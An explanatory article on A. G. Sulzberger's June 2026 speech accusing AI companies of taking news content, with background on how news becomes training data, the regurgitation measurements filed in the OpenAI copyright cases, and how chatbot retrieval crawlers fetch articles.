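# A. G. Sulzberger's June 2026 call for news publishers to fight AI "theft"

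## The speech in Marseille and the background to it

On 1 June 2026 A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, told news executives in Marseille that artificial intelligence companies had built their products on "a brazen theft of intellectual property". He was opening the World News Media Congress, the annual meeting of WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers. The speech was titled "AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square", and the Reuters Institute, which studies journalism at the University of Oxford, republished it in full as *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*. Sulzberger described how AI companies use news articles and how he expected this to affect newspapers and the public. He then gave the publishers eight pieces of advice, four on resisting the companies and four on adapting their own organisations.

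According to McDowell's (2026) account of a conversation at Stanford's business school, Sulzberger belongs to the fifth generation of his family to lead the Times, a 175-year-old newspaper with the largest circulation in the United States. Meredith Kopit Levien has been the company's chief executive since 2020. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien*, the paper has spent the past decade building a thriving subscription business. That makes it an exception in an industry that Sulzberger described as struggling to survive. It also influences some of his advice, which poorer publishers may find hard to follow.

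The Congress met at the Palais du Pharo from 1 to 3 June. It drew more than 1,300 delegates from 60 countries, the most in WAN-IFRA's history, according to The Media Leader's *New York Times publisher warns journalism faces its ‘Napster moment’*. Other speakers at the opening addressed much the same theme. Ladina Heimgartner, WAN-IFRA's president, complained that the people who pay to produce facts are the only ones not paid when machines sell them. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, said that the Commission had begun preparing a revision of its 2019 Copyright Directive. Catherine Pégard, France's culture minister, was more conciliatory than Sulzberger and said that dialogue that respected copyright would always be better than litigation.

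### Terms the argument depends on

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the company OpenAI launched in November 2022, runs on one. Developers train a model by having it predict text in a very large collection of documents, called the training data, and adjusting its internal numbers to make its predictions more accurate. Much of that text comes from the web, where programs called crawlers, or bots, automatically visit and copy pages.

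A model's training stops at some date, so it does not cover later news. Chatbots make up for this with retrieval. When a user asks a question, the system fetches web pages or search results and bases its answer on them. The News/Media Alliance (2024), a trade body of American publishers, told the US Copyright Office that retrieval raised a further concern beyond training, because the system draws on additional material that the AI company may not have permission to use. A newspaper may therefore object both to the past use of its archive in training and to a chatbot paraphrasing its scoop an hour after publication.

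Copyright is the legal right to control the copying of an original work. It protects a reporter's wording but not the facts, which anyone may repeat. American law also allows some unlicensed copying under the defence of fair use, which courts judge on four statutory factors. An AI company that would rather not rely on this defence can sign a licensing deal, a contract to pay a publisher for stated uses of its work.

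This became urgent for publishers within a few months. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalism Zero*, a study of how publishers and technology platforms deal with each other, treats the launch of ChatGPT as a rough starting point. The chatbot had 100 million active users within two months. Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, and by February 2023 Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, had announced that the technology was part of its Bing search engine. Readers had long reached newspapers through search engines, whose owners were now building products that could answer readers directly.

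### The argument

Sulzberger began by listing four ingredients of an AI model: talent, computing equipment, energy and data. He said AI companies pay their engineers lavishly and pay for chips and electricity, but take the data "without consent or compensation". He disliked the word "data" because he thought it made books, films, music and journalism sound like a bulk commodity, and he proposed "copyrighted content" as the accurate name. He said Meta had trained a model on a database of pirated books, and Perplexity, an AI search company, had copied websites despite their owners' explicit objections. He also said that OpenAI had lobbied the American government for legal immunity, and that even Anthropic, which has a reputation for caring about ethics, had been unwilling to pay for the journalism in its products.

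Sulzberger also responded to the AI companies' defences. They say they take only facts, which nobody owns, but he said a chatbot can give out those facts only because the company copied whole articles, including their wording. They also complain that deals take too long and cost too much, and he replied that data centres take longer and cost far more. He denied that fair use covers copying that substitutes for the original. He thought the United States would weaken itself in its competition with China if it gave up the protections its creative industries depend on.

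Sulzberger is right that the companies can clearly afford to pay, but that does not settle whether they are legally required to. His claim that they "violate settled law" was too strong, because the Times was still waiting for a court to decide that question in its own suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The suit had by then lasted two and a half years and, by his account, cost more than $20 million.

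The comparison with chips also needs care, because a newspaper still has its article after a company copies it, unlike a factory whose chip is stolen. Any harm to the newspaper must come from what the company goes on to sell, so Sulzberger's argument depends heavily on his next claim, that AI products keep the audience.

He described an older bargain between publishers and technology companies, the compact of the open web. Search and social media companies took an increasing share of the advertising money that had once gone to newspapers, but they sent publishers a much larger audience through links (referral traffic). He said the bargain was lopsided but still a real exchange. AI answers weaken it because readers who have the answer have less reason to click. His main example was Google, although he granted that it still sends publishers far more readers than competing AI products do. He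 said this second kind of taking happens "countless times every single day" and affects paywalled articles as well as free ones.

Publishers earn less from advertising when fewer people visit their sites, and they will struggle to win new subscribers if people can get the substance of a paid article from a chatbot for free. Sulzberger doubted that licensing deals or micropayments (small sums for each article a bot copies) would make up the loss, and he noted that many smaller publishers had received no offer. With less revenue, publishers employ fewer people to do original reporting, by which he meant going to places, talking to people and uncovering information that was not already public.

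Sulzberger conceded that the news industry had been shrinking for two decades before ChatGPT, under pressure from the internet, the smartphone and social media. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore cannot show whether a fall in traffic or employment since 2022 was caused by AI or continued the earlier decline. His claim about AI was also partly a forecast. He said that the disruption was "poised to be" more damaging than the earlier ones, and he warned publishers who felt comfortable that "these early swells herald an approaching tsunami".

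Sulzberger said the damage would then spread to the public. He said AI products "mine the public record but struggle to add to it", misreport the news and express uncertainty poorly, and that their makers do not track or correct errors as a newspaper would. He expected more propaganda and fabricated material, and fewer people whose job is to establish what happened. Where a local newspaper closes, he said, neighbours trust one another less and corruption rises.

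In the end the AI companies would suffer too, since they would have depleted their best source of new information. Sulzberger called this a "tragedy of the civic commons", after the economists' tragedy of the commons, in which everyone draws on a shared resource and nobody has enough reason to maintain it. The comparison explains why AI companies don't pay for journalism unprompted, even though it is so valuable to them. A company that pays for reporting bears the whole cost, while its rivals get much of the benefit. Appealing to the companies' long-term interest will not do much to change that. Courts, legislatures or joint bargaining might, and Sulzberger's advice to publishers relies on all three.

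Publishers faced the legal wrong and the commercial threat at the same time, and Sulzberger treated them as one story, but a remedy for the first may do little about the second. An AI company could pay for every article it uses and still send nobody to the newspaper's website. And if a court ruled that training is lawful, readers would still stop at the chatbot's answer.

### What he was not claiming

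Sulzberger expected technology executives to call him anti-AI, and he admitted that a 175-year-old newspaper complaining about disruption fits a familiar pattern. He objected to choices that AI companies were making and could make differently, and said he did not consider AI or the companies that control it inherently bad or evil. Times journalists were already using AI to report, edit and distribute their work, with people making the decisions, and he thought that a publisher who avoided the technology would fail.

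He also denied asking for protection from competition, and said he would welcome technology companies hiring their own reporters and sending them out to find things. He did not object to selling journalism to AI companies either. The Times has its own licensing deals, including one with Amazon, as Tobitt (2026) pointed out in *New York Times chief*, in the British trade publication Press Gazette. A publisher can consistently sue a company that copied without asking and sell to one that asked, which weakens one easy charge of hypocrisy. But "theft", as Sulzberger uses the word, then depends on permission and price, since he did not object to machines reading newspapers as such.

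### The eight recommendations

Four pieces of advice concerned the defence of publishers' work against AI companies:

1. Stand up for your rights. Intellectual property rights hold only if their owners insist on them, which takes courage and sometimes money.
2. Deal carefully. A licensing deal is reasonable, but a publisher should ask whether the payment comes close to fair value and whether it keeps a meaningful say over how the AI company uses its work.
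3. Push your legislators. Sulzberger's starter list asked for intact copyright protection, bots that identify themselves, disclosure of when and how AI companies use news, and legal responsibility for defamatory AI output.
4. Join together, with other publishers and with other creative industries. He suggested trade associations and amicus briefs, which are filings by outsiders who want to inform or persuade a court, and he told publishers to study how the music business got through its struggle with Napster, the service that let people share pirated songs.

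The other four concerned the news organisations themselves:

1. Use AI the right way. Set standards for responsible use, then be aggressive and creative within them.
2. Be a destination first. Meet new readers on technology platforms where necessary, but teach them that it is better to come to you directly.
3. Focus on original reporting. Clickbait, aggregation and quick opinion made newspapers interchangeable, and the economics of that approach will get worse.
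4. Explain why journalism matters, because AI companies have large marketing budgets and advertise only the benefits of their work.

Sulzberger called these "a few ideas" and said he expected better ones to come from the people in the room. A small newspaper can decide on its own to do more original reporting, if it can find the money. Pressing a legislature or enforcing a copyright against a company the size of Microsoft is harder to do alone, and he acknowledged that most publishers cannot afford to go to court. All but the largest publishers would therefore have to rely largely on his suggestion to "join together", which he discussed only briefly. He pointed them towards existing trade associations and proposed no new body, fund or timetable.

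He ended with the Silicon Valley slogan "information wants to be free", which publishers had once accepted, including the Times for a while. Its author, the writer Stewart Brand, had also said that information wants to be expensive, because it is so valuable. Sulzberger told his audience that they must not be so naive again.

### Reception

The audience applauded the speech loudly, according to the Jakarta Post's *New York Times publisher slams AI companies' 'brazen theft' from news outlets* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. The Audiencers' *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026* (2026), a trade summary of the three-day Congress, describes the speech as the event's "hardest line" and calls the passage on the four ingredients the most effective. The British magazine InPublishing got permission to print the text in its July/August issue, and its columnist Evelegh called the speech "excellent"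 in *AI, Journalism and the Uncertain Future of the Public Square*. Brodner shared long extracts with his newsletter's readers in *The Speech We Have Needed*.

Support also came from other newspapers. In *Mensaje a la IA*, written from Marseille for Argentina's La Nación, Saguier (2026) asked in the headline how long the plagiarism would go on, and joked that newspaper editors now shared a worry with Pope Leo XIV, who had just devoted his first encyclical to AI. In July, Reuters editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni took a similar position, calling AI an "existential" threat to journalism unless publishers receive fair payment, as Katz (2026) reported in *Reuters Editor Warns AI Poses ‘Existential’ Threat to Journalism*.

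Few people outside the news industry heard about the speech. In *Why Aren't Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?*, Hertsgaard (2026) found little coverage beyond articles in Le Monde, Variety and Press Gazette, and excerpts in The Seattle Times. The New York Times did not report its own publisher's speech; the business side of the company issued the text as a press release. Hertsgaard, who runs the media collaboration Covering Climate Now, attributed the lack of coverage to newsrooms' old habit of rarely reporting on themselves or their competitors. If he is right, that habit is at odds with Sulzberger's eighth recommendation, that publishers should explain to the public why journalism matters.

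Hertsgaard was an enthusiastic supporter and in places went further than the speech. He wrote that Sulzberger had accused the AI companies of being criminals, but Sulzberger, though he spoke of theft, described civil lawsuits over copyright. Hertsgaard also gave AI companies' theft as one reason the United States had lost journalists and newspapers over the past two decades. Sulzberger had attributed those losses to waves of disruption before AI.

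OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity seem not to have answered the speech directly. Neither AFP's report nor Tobitt's includes a response from any of them. The Times was already suing three of the four, so those three could respond in court. The industry had made its opposing case well before June. The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group backed by Google, wants the government to declare that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*, Pedigo (2025) argued on behalf of Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade body, that the proposal would devalue publishers' work and erode the market for licences. Sulzberger had met the same disagreement when he made his case at Stanford's business school earlier in 2026. According to Mediaite's *NY Times Publisher*, people in Silicon Valley treat information "less as property and more as input".

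The most pointed criticism of the speech came from a supporter of its cause, Branko Brkic, the former editor-in-chief of the South African news site Daily Maverick and founder of Project Kontinuum. He thought the speech powerful and wanted more leaders to talk that way, but said Sulzberger needed to speak for all news media and produce a plan that thousands of struggling newsrooms could sign up to. Without one, Brkic wrote, it would remain "a very good speech". The objection is fair because Sulzberger had called the profession "too fragmented", and eight pieces of optional advice will not by themselves make it less fragmented.

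### What Sulzberger and Kopit Levien said later

Three weeks after Marseille, on 22 June, Kopit Levien spoke at an Axios event in Cannes. She was confident that the law was on the Times's side, according to Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026). She repeated the argument that AI companies are using up the journalism they depend on, saying that without a sustainable business for independent journalism, "there won't be anything to move through the LLMs" (large language models). When the interviewer, Sara Fischer, asked what the Times would do if it lost, Kopit Levien said the company had worked for years "to build resilience" to changes in technology by investing in its journalism and in products to support it. The Times also has a large base of subscribers to fall back on, and a publisher without one would have to answer Fischer's question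 differently.

In July Sulzberger said more about how a newsroom should use AI in an interview with the technology magazine Wired. Schuler (2026) recounts Sulzberger's main example in *Journalismus in den USA*, an essay for the German news service KNA. A Times reporter covering the war in Gaza used AI to sort through millions of images of bomb craters; the software drastically reduced the number, and the reporter checked the remaining images himself. Sulzberger added that a news organisation need not be first with a new technology, and he criticised publishers that had let AI write and publish articles, some under the names of invented authors. In Marseille he had told newsrooms to be "aggressive and creative" with AI, but in the Wired interview he put more stress on waiting, experimenting and keeping a journalist in charge. Schuler also quotes him with a slogan that is not in the Marseille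 text: "We are not anti-tech. We are anti-theft."

Schuler also described a case that slightly complicates Sulzberger's picture. At the Black Hat security conference in August, OpenAI unexpectedly disclosed details of a hacking attack. RuntimeWire, a small project whose AI agents research, write and publish the news, published its story more than three hours before any of the reporters in the hall. It had not sent a reporter or interviewed anyone. This is consistent with Sulzberger's view that AI works from what is already available. Still, much of what newspapers print is prompt reporting of public announcements like this one.

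On 10 November, Sulzberger spoke with Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, at the University of Chicago's Institute of Politics. They discussed the evolution of *The New York Times* and the future of independent journalism, according to Reynaga-Castro (2026) in *New York Times Publisher A. G. Sulzberger Talks Evolution of the Paper*.

Kopit Levien had made the firmest statement of what the Times wants two months earlier, at a media conference in New York on 9 September. *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies* (Katz, 2026) reports that she said of AI companies, "They have to pay us." She said that any company using Times journalism to develop generative AI needs a commercial agreement that rests on the paper's permission, gives it control over the use of its work, and pays a price it considers fair and sustainable. In June Sulzberger had advised publishers to ask whether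 an offer came close to fair value and left them a meaningful say. By September the Times was presenting both as conditions, and Kopit Levien said that the company was "not letting anybody off" and would enforce its rights where necessary.

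## How news articles become training data

Sulzberger's complaint that AI companies copy whole articles fairly describes how developers have built these systems. A model learns from the running text of documents, so someone must first copy that text. OpenAI gave its own account of the process on 4 September 2026, when it asked a federal court in New York for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) against two groups of copyright owners, one made up of book authors and the other of news publishers, including the Times.

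OpenAI's account covers its older models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI has published little about the data behind GPT-4, and most AI companies conceal their sources. The public evidence is therefore much better for training up to about 2024 than for the models people use today.

### Collecting the text

A useful model needs hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of words, according to OpenAI's (2026) brief against the authors. Developers start from existing copies of the web rather than gather that much text one website at a time. The best known copies come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls billions of pages and releases the results for free in monthly snapshots. OpenAI used a filtered version. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) puts the number of the paper's records in Common Crawl at 16 million or more unique ones, including recipes and product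 reviews, and over 66 million in total.

Some of these articles were behind a paywall. Common Crawl's program collects their full text anyway because it never runs the code that checks whether a visitor has a subscription, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land. OpenAI replied in October that it had bypassed no paywalls and had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, according to *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary by PayAuthors, a site that follows copyright cases for writers. The two accounts can both be true, because OpenAI would have had no paywall to bypass if Common Crawl had already collected an article.

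A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit, though crawlers can technically ignore it. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) points out that Common Crawl obeys only the version of the file in place on the day of the crawl. Common Crawl's data go back to 2008, so a newspaper that first blocked crawlers in 2023 did not affect copies collected over the previous fifteen years.

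OpenAI also built its own collections. For GPT-2, in 2019, it made WebText from the pages behind 45 million links posted on the discussion site Reddit, on the theory that a link someone chose to share probably leads to something worth reading. The Times's website ranked fifth among the sources, with 333,160 entries, or about 0.7 per cent of the links. OpenAI used a larger successor, WebText2, in training GPT-3.

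The New York Times Annotated Corpus consists entirely of newspaper articles. It has nearly everything the Times published between 1 January 1987 and 19 June 2007, more than 1.8 million articles in all. Researchers liked it because it was tidy. *Computing n-Gram Statistics in MapReduce* (2012), a paper on counting sequences of words, contrasts its proper language and few typing errors with the mess of ordinary web pages. According to PPC Land's report on the publishers' September brief, OpenAI got the corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data, under a licence limited to non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI denies having fine-tuned GPT-3 on the corpus, which would mean training the existing model further on it. As reported, the denial does not cover other models or other uses of the corpus.

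OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its brief against the news publishers, says that the company wanted a broad sweep of internet text and did not target news. That seems right for Common Crawl, but it is harder to say of the Annotated Corpus, which a company has to acquire deliberately.

### From web page to prediction

A saved web page consists mostly of code that tells a browser what to display. A model trained on it would produce more code, so OpenAI runs scripts that pick out the readable text and discard the rest. This step can remove bylines and copyright notices, and the publishers are suing over that too.

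Developers then filter the text. The best public record of this step covers C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the main rules. The filters dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and every page that had fewer than five sentences, contained a word from a list of obscenities, or did not look like English. About 156 billion of 1.4 trillion tokens remained. A news story passes these tests easily because it is made of complete sentences, but a line such as "By Jane Smith" is dropped because it has no full stop.

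Developers then remove duplicates and decide how often to use each source, two steps that can work against each other. OpenAI deletes extra copies of repeated passages, but it has also written that "datasets we view as higher-quality are sampled more frequently". In GPT-3, WebText2 supplied 22 per cent of the training mix although it held less than 4 per cent of the tokens, so its pages counted at least five and a half times as much as their length alone would have warranted. This extra weight also applied to Times articles, which made up 1.23 per cent of the sources in OpenWebText2, a public reconstruction of the collection.

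Software converts the documents into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each with its own number, and cuts them into excerpts. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token in an excerpt. In OpenAI's example, the excerpt is "drink red wine with", and the model might give "chicken" a probability of 35 per cent and "beef" 20 per cent. If the document continues with "beef", the training program calculates an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Here the error is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61; if the model had given "beef" 35 per cent, it would have been about 1.05. The program then changes the model's internal numbers, called parameters, by a tiny amount to make "beef" more likely. Training repeats this process an enormous number of times.

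### What the finished model holds

Training produces a list of parameters, 175 billion of them in GPT-3. The model contains no folder of newspaper articles and does not look up an article when a user asks a question. OpenAI says the model "does not store any particular excerpt of training data during pretraining". The New York Times says the parameters encode retrievable copies of many of its articles.

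For most articles, training on each excerpt slightly adjusts the model's parameters. These adjustments contribute to its grammar, style and general knowledge, but nobody could reconstruct the original wording from them. For a minority of passages, the adjustments add up until the model, given the first few words, assigns a high probability to each correct next word in turn. Researchers call this memorisation. The model doesn't store the passage as text, but the right prompt makes it reproduce the passage. Whether the law should treat that as a copy is a question for the court.

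The training collection does contain the articles, and it continues to exist after training. The publishers' lawyers and experts inspected OpenAI's collections on laptops in a closely controlled room in San Francisco. According to OpenAI's brief, as PPC Land reports it, the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, and their experts contend that 6.3 million of them were in the training data. The Times and the Daily News group, a chain of American regional papers, ask for judgment only where OpenAI's copy contains at least 80 per cent of an article's three-word sequences and shares a run of sixteen words with it.

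### How much of the data is journalism, and how much it matters

Sulzberger said that news publishers own five of the top ten sites used to train some of the most popular models, and that one widely used training dataset drew more proprietary material from the Times than from anyone else. He named neither the models nor the dataset, but both claims fit C4. A Washington Post analysis in April 2023 found five news outlets among the ten largest sites in C4: the Times, the Los Angeles Times, The Guardian, Forbes and HuffPost. Dodge and colleagues found that the largest site by number of tokens is Google's patent database, so the second claim fits C4 only because it is limited to proprietary material.

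The rankings hold up, but they make journalism sound like a bigger part of the data than it was. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a survey of ten training collections, found that the Times supplied more pages to C4 than any other site, but that these were less than 0.05 per cent of the total. The share is small because C4 has hundreds of millions of pages from a huge number of websites. C4 is also a filtered copy of the web as it stood in April 2019. Google used it for T5 and the Switch Transformer, which are now several generations old, and a ranking of its sources does not show what went into a model trained in 2026.

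Sulzberger's other two claims concern the value of the data. OpenAI did tell a committee of the British House of Lords, in evidence that became public in January 2024, that it would be "impossible" to train the leading models of the day without copyrighted work. Its reason was that copyright covers nearly everything people write, including blog posts, forum comments and scraps of computer code. This admission concerned copyrighted work in general and does not show that a model needs newspapers.

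In a June 2023 post on his personal blog, OpenAI engineer James Betker wrote that he had noticed that models of different designs behave much alike when trained for long enough on the same data. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". This is an informed opinion rather than an experimental finding, and he did not discuss news in particular.

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of removing news from training data, and their results are awkward for publishers. They trained three small models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens apiece. The first was trained on a standard web collection, the second on the same collection without sites that had opted out of crawling, and the third on a version that also left out 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4 per cent of the tokens. Their average scores on ten tests of general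 knowledge and reasoning were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6 per cent, respectively. Leaving out the news publishers also did not lower scores on questions about political claims or changing facts.

The researchers' explanation is that other sites republish news articles and repeat the facts in them. In the unfiltered collection, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a 50-word run with something on the Times's website. After the opt-outs the figure was 0.267 per cent, about three-quarters of the original overlap. A developer can apparently do without newspapers' own websites, but partly because it still gets their reporting from elsewhere. Nobody has tested what a model would be like if the reporting had never existed.

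The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and multiple-choice tests do not measure how well a model writes or whether it has a detailed grasp of one city's politics. Respecting the opt-outs did make the models worse at resisting deliberately falsified claims, a skill the researchers thought newspaper articles might improve. Sulzberger's view that high-quality reporting is especially valuable for training is plausible, and OpenAI's decision to give WebText2 extra weight somewhat supports it. But the public evidence does not show that any one newspaper is hard to replace.

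### Why models sometimes regurgitate

Regurgitation is the word-for-word reproduction of training text, and its main cause is repetition of that text in the training data. A model trained on thousands of documents containing the opening of the Gettysburg Address learns to reproduce it exactly, which is desirable. It can learn a much-quoted newspaper paragraph in the same way. OpenAI concedes that pretraining does not distinguish phrases that are common because they belong to the language from phrases that are common because a particular copyrighted work is popular.

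The articles most at risk are therefore likely to be famous ones, as the Times's best examples are. In December 2023, The New York Times (2023) filed one hundred examples of GPT-4 continuing its articles nearly word for word, including a well-known investigation of Apple's overseas factories. Its complaint also shows ChatGPT producing several paragraphs of "Snow Fall", a prize-winning account of an avalanche, for a user who said they were "paywalled out".

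OpenAI called regurgitation "a rare bug" soon afterwards. To prevent it, the company removes duplicates from its training data, which it says it has done since GPT-2, and trains models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also checks answers, as the model generates them, against an index of passages that internal tests had shown to be prone to regurgitation. The index covers only part of the training data because checking every answer against all of it would be infeasible.

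Fan and colleagues found that respecting opt-outs, which means leaving the text out of training, also reduced memorisation of copyrighted text, although the models learned less of what that text contained. Memorisation varies greatly between works and between models. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel, but that even the largest models they examined had not memorised most of the books they tested.

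### The measurements filed in September 2026

Both sides in the news cases hired experts to measure regurgitation. The results below come from OpenAI's brief, which is also the main public source for the publishers' tests because much of the evidence in the publishers' own brief is redacted.

| Test | Whose experts | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of ordinary chats | OpenAI's | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
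| Prompts about articles | OpenAI's | More than 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen works | No regurgitation |
| Adversarial prompts | OpenAI's | More than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 works, one from each outlet | 2.3 per cent of the works' text on average |
| Forced extraction | The Times's, the Daily News group's and Ziff Davis's | More than 250 million prompts, with non-public models and settings unavailable in ChatGPT | Parts of under 2.6 per cent of the works; on average under 4.4 per cent of each |

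Twenty-four passages in 20 million conversations is 0.00012 per cent, or about one in 833,000. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates, at most 0.00011 per cent for the Times and the Daily News group together. The longest passages that OpenAI reports from these searches were 29 and 43 words long. On this evidence, hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles word for word.

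Most of those conversations had nothing to do with the news, so the rate does not show how likely regurgitation is when someone asks about an article. It also leaves out paraphrase. Even at such a low rate, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 such passages, and the publishers say that OpenAI has archived tens of billions of conversations.

The publishers' larger complaint is about the sample itself. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the five groups of publishers call themselves, accused OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued and of replacing about a tenth of the logs chosen for the sample of 20 million. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called it "unusable". A later version still blacked out many of the publishers' names and web addresses, which made it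 harder to search. The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample at all, but the court had not ruled on the motion when the September briefs were filed.

These objections are serious, but they probably don't explain the low rate. In March, Wang had ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced its output filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). With the sample, that makes 108 million. PPC Land notes that the experts' opening reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, or about one in 1.6 million. The older logs therefore don't seem to have contained many copied articles. But they include no live web searches, so they can't show how often those searches reproduce articles.

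OpenAI's test, which found no cases among 710 randomly chosen works, also does not prove that there are none. By a standard statistical rule, the true share could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, or some 45,000 of the 10.8 million works.

The forced extraction was a search for what the models could be made to produce. Its percentages can make the results look smaller or larger than they are. A figure of under 2.6 per cent could still mean as many as 157,000 articles if that ceiling applied to the Times's six million works alone, while 4.4 per cent of a thousand-word article is 44 words. In the authors' case, an expert sent more than 5.3 million prompts, and the longest run of consecutive words they produced was 1,899, from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is 0.62 per cent of the novel, though it is also longer than most newspaper articles.

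Models rarely reproduce articles in ordinary chats but can be made to do so in tests, because three conditions must be met at once. The model must have memorised the passage, the prompt must lead into it, usually by supplying the words just before it, and the safeguards must fail to stop the answer. Each condition is uncommon in everyday use, and all three together are extremely rare. The publishers' experts supplied millions of suitable prompts and used models and settings that ordinary users do not have, so their results depended mostly on whether the model had memorised the passage. Their tests are therefore better evidence than the chat logs of what the model's parameters contain, though the logs better show what readers receive.

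## How chatbots collect news while answering questions

A company may copy an article only once to train a model, but a chatbot can fetch news again whenever someone asks about it. That is why Sulzberger said in Marseille that the taking happens "countless times every single day". Figures from TollBit, a startup that helps publishers charge AI companies for access, support the general point. Its *State of the Bots* reports that retrieval bots overtook training bots in early 2025 on the websites TollBit monitors. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, using later TollBit data, reports that training crawls fell by about 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while retrieval visits rose by about 33 per cent. By the end of the year these sites were getting one visit from an AI bot for every 31 from people.

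### From question to answer

ChatGPT looks things up on the web through a feature called Browse. OpenAI's September 2026 brief explains the feature with an exchange from 26 September 2024, in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene was expected to make landfall. According to OpenAI and PPC Land, such a question goes through five stages, and all but the second can involve copying a newspaper's work.

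1. **Indexing.** Before anyone asks, Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, visits news sites and copies their pages into the index behind the Bing search engine.
2. **Query.** ChatGPT turns the question into a search query and adds context. In OpenAI's example, "when does MoMA open today" becomes "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026".
3. **Results.** Bing returns links with short snippets of text from the pages, so OpenAI now holds a copy of the snippets.
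4. **Fetching.** ChatGPT decides from the results which pages look relevant and requests them from the publishers' websites. OpenAI receives the page, and Browse picks out a limited excerpt for the model.
5. **Answer.** The model combines excerpts from several pages into an answer with links. OpenAI says that users never see the excerpts and that the model limits how many words come from any one source. An answer that still repeats an article's wording is a further copy.

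OpenAI says that in over 96 per cent of the instances in which the publishers accuse Browse of copying, it received only a snippet from Bing and never contacted the newspaper's website. If so, OpenAI itself fetched far fewer articles than the publishers' total suggests. But the figure does not measure how often ChatGPT's answers relied on a full article, because a search returns many results and the system opens only some of them. If it received 25 results and opened one, 96 per cent would be snippets only, but the answer could still be based mainly on the page it opened.

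The snippets also exist only because Microsoft had already copied the pages. The publishers' September motion asks for judgment on the retrieval claim against Microsoft only. They say the same claim against OpenAI must wait until the court rules on their request for sanctions over deleted chat logs. Whether fair use excuses any of these copies is a separate question.

### Three kinds of crawler

AI companies use different crawlers for different jobs, and a publisher can treat each one differently.

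| Purpose | When it visits | OpenAI's crawler | Anthropic's crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | In advance, to collect text for future models | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Search index | In advance, so that the chatbot can find the page later | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| User request | When a user's question calls for the page | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

A newspaper can block GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot. OpenAI says that if a newspaper blocks OAI-SearchBot, its articles will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though ChatGPT may still show a plain link to the site. If the newspaper allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search.

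The companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to crawlers acting on a user's request. OpenAI said in March 2023 that ChatGPT-User would obey it. In December 2025 it removed that assurance from its documentation, where it now says the rules may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity takes the same view of its crawler, and Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. Anthropic says all three of its crawlers obey the file, according to PPC Land.

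OpenAI's reasoning is fairly persuasive when a user pastes in a link, because an ordinary browser would also load that page without checking robots.txt. It is weaker for the hurricane question, where the user asked for a fact and OpenAI's software chose which newspapers to visit.

Publishers risk losing far more visits by blocking Google's crawler than by blocking OpenAI's. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for more than a fifth of all domains, classes Googlebot as a crawler that collects pages for both search and training. A publisher that blocks it also gives up its place in Google's search results. Digiday reports that Google supplies roughly 80 per cent of the referral traffic in TollBit's data, while AI tools supply about 0.12 per cent.

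Even so, blocking AI companies may reduce publishers' traffic. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The loss appeared in data on people's browsing, so it was not just a drop in bot visits. But the publishers chose whether to block, so other differences between those that did and those that didn't might explain part of the loss.

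### How bots get past the controls

A robots.txt file is only a request. Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET and Mashable, argued that OpenAI had broken the American law against bypassing digital locks by ignoring its robots.txt instructions. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025), the judge in the OpenAI cases, dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. Under this ruling, a publisher in his court needs more than an ignored robots.txt file to win a digital-locks claim. The ruling does not make the copying lawful, and Ziff Davis's main copyright claims went ahead.

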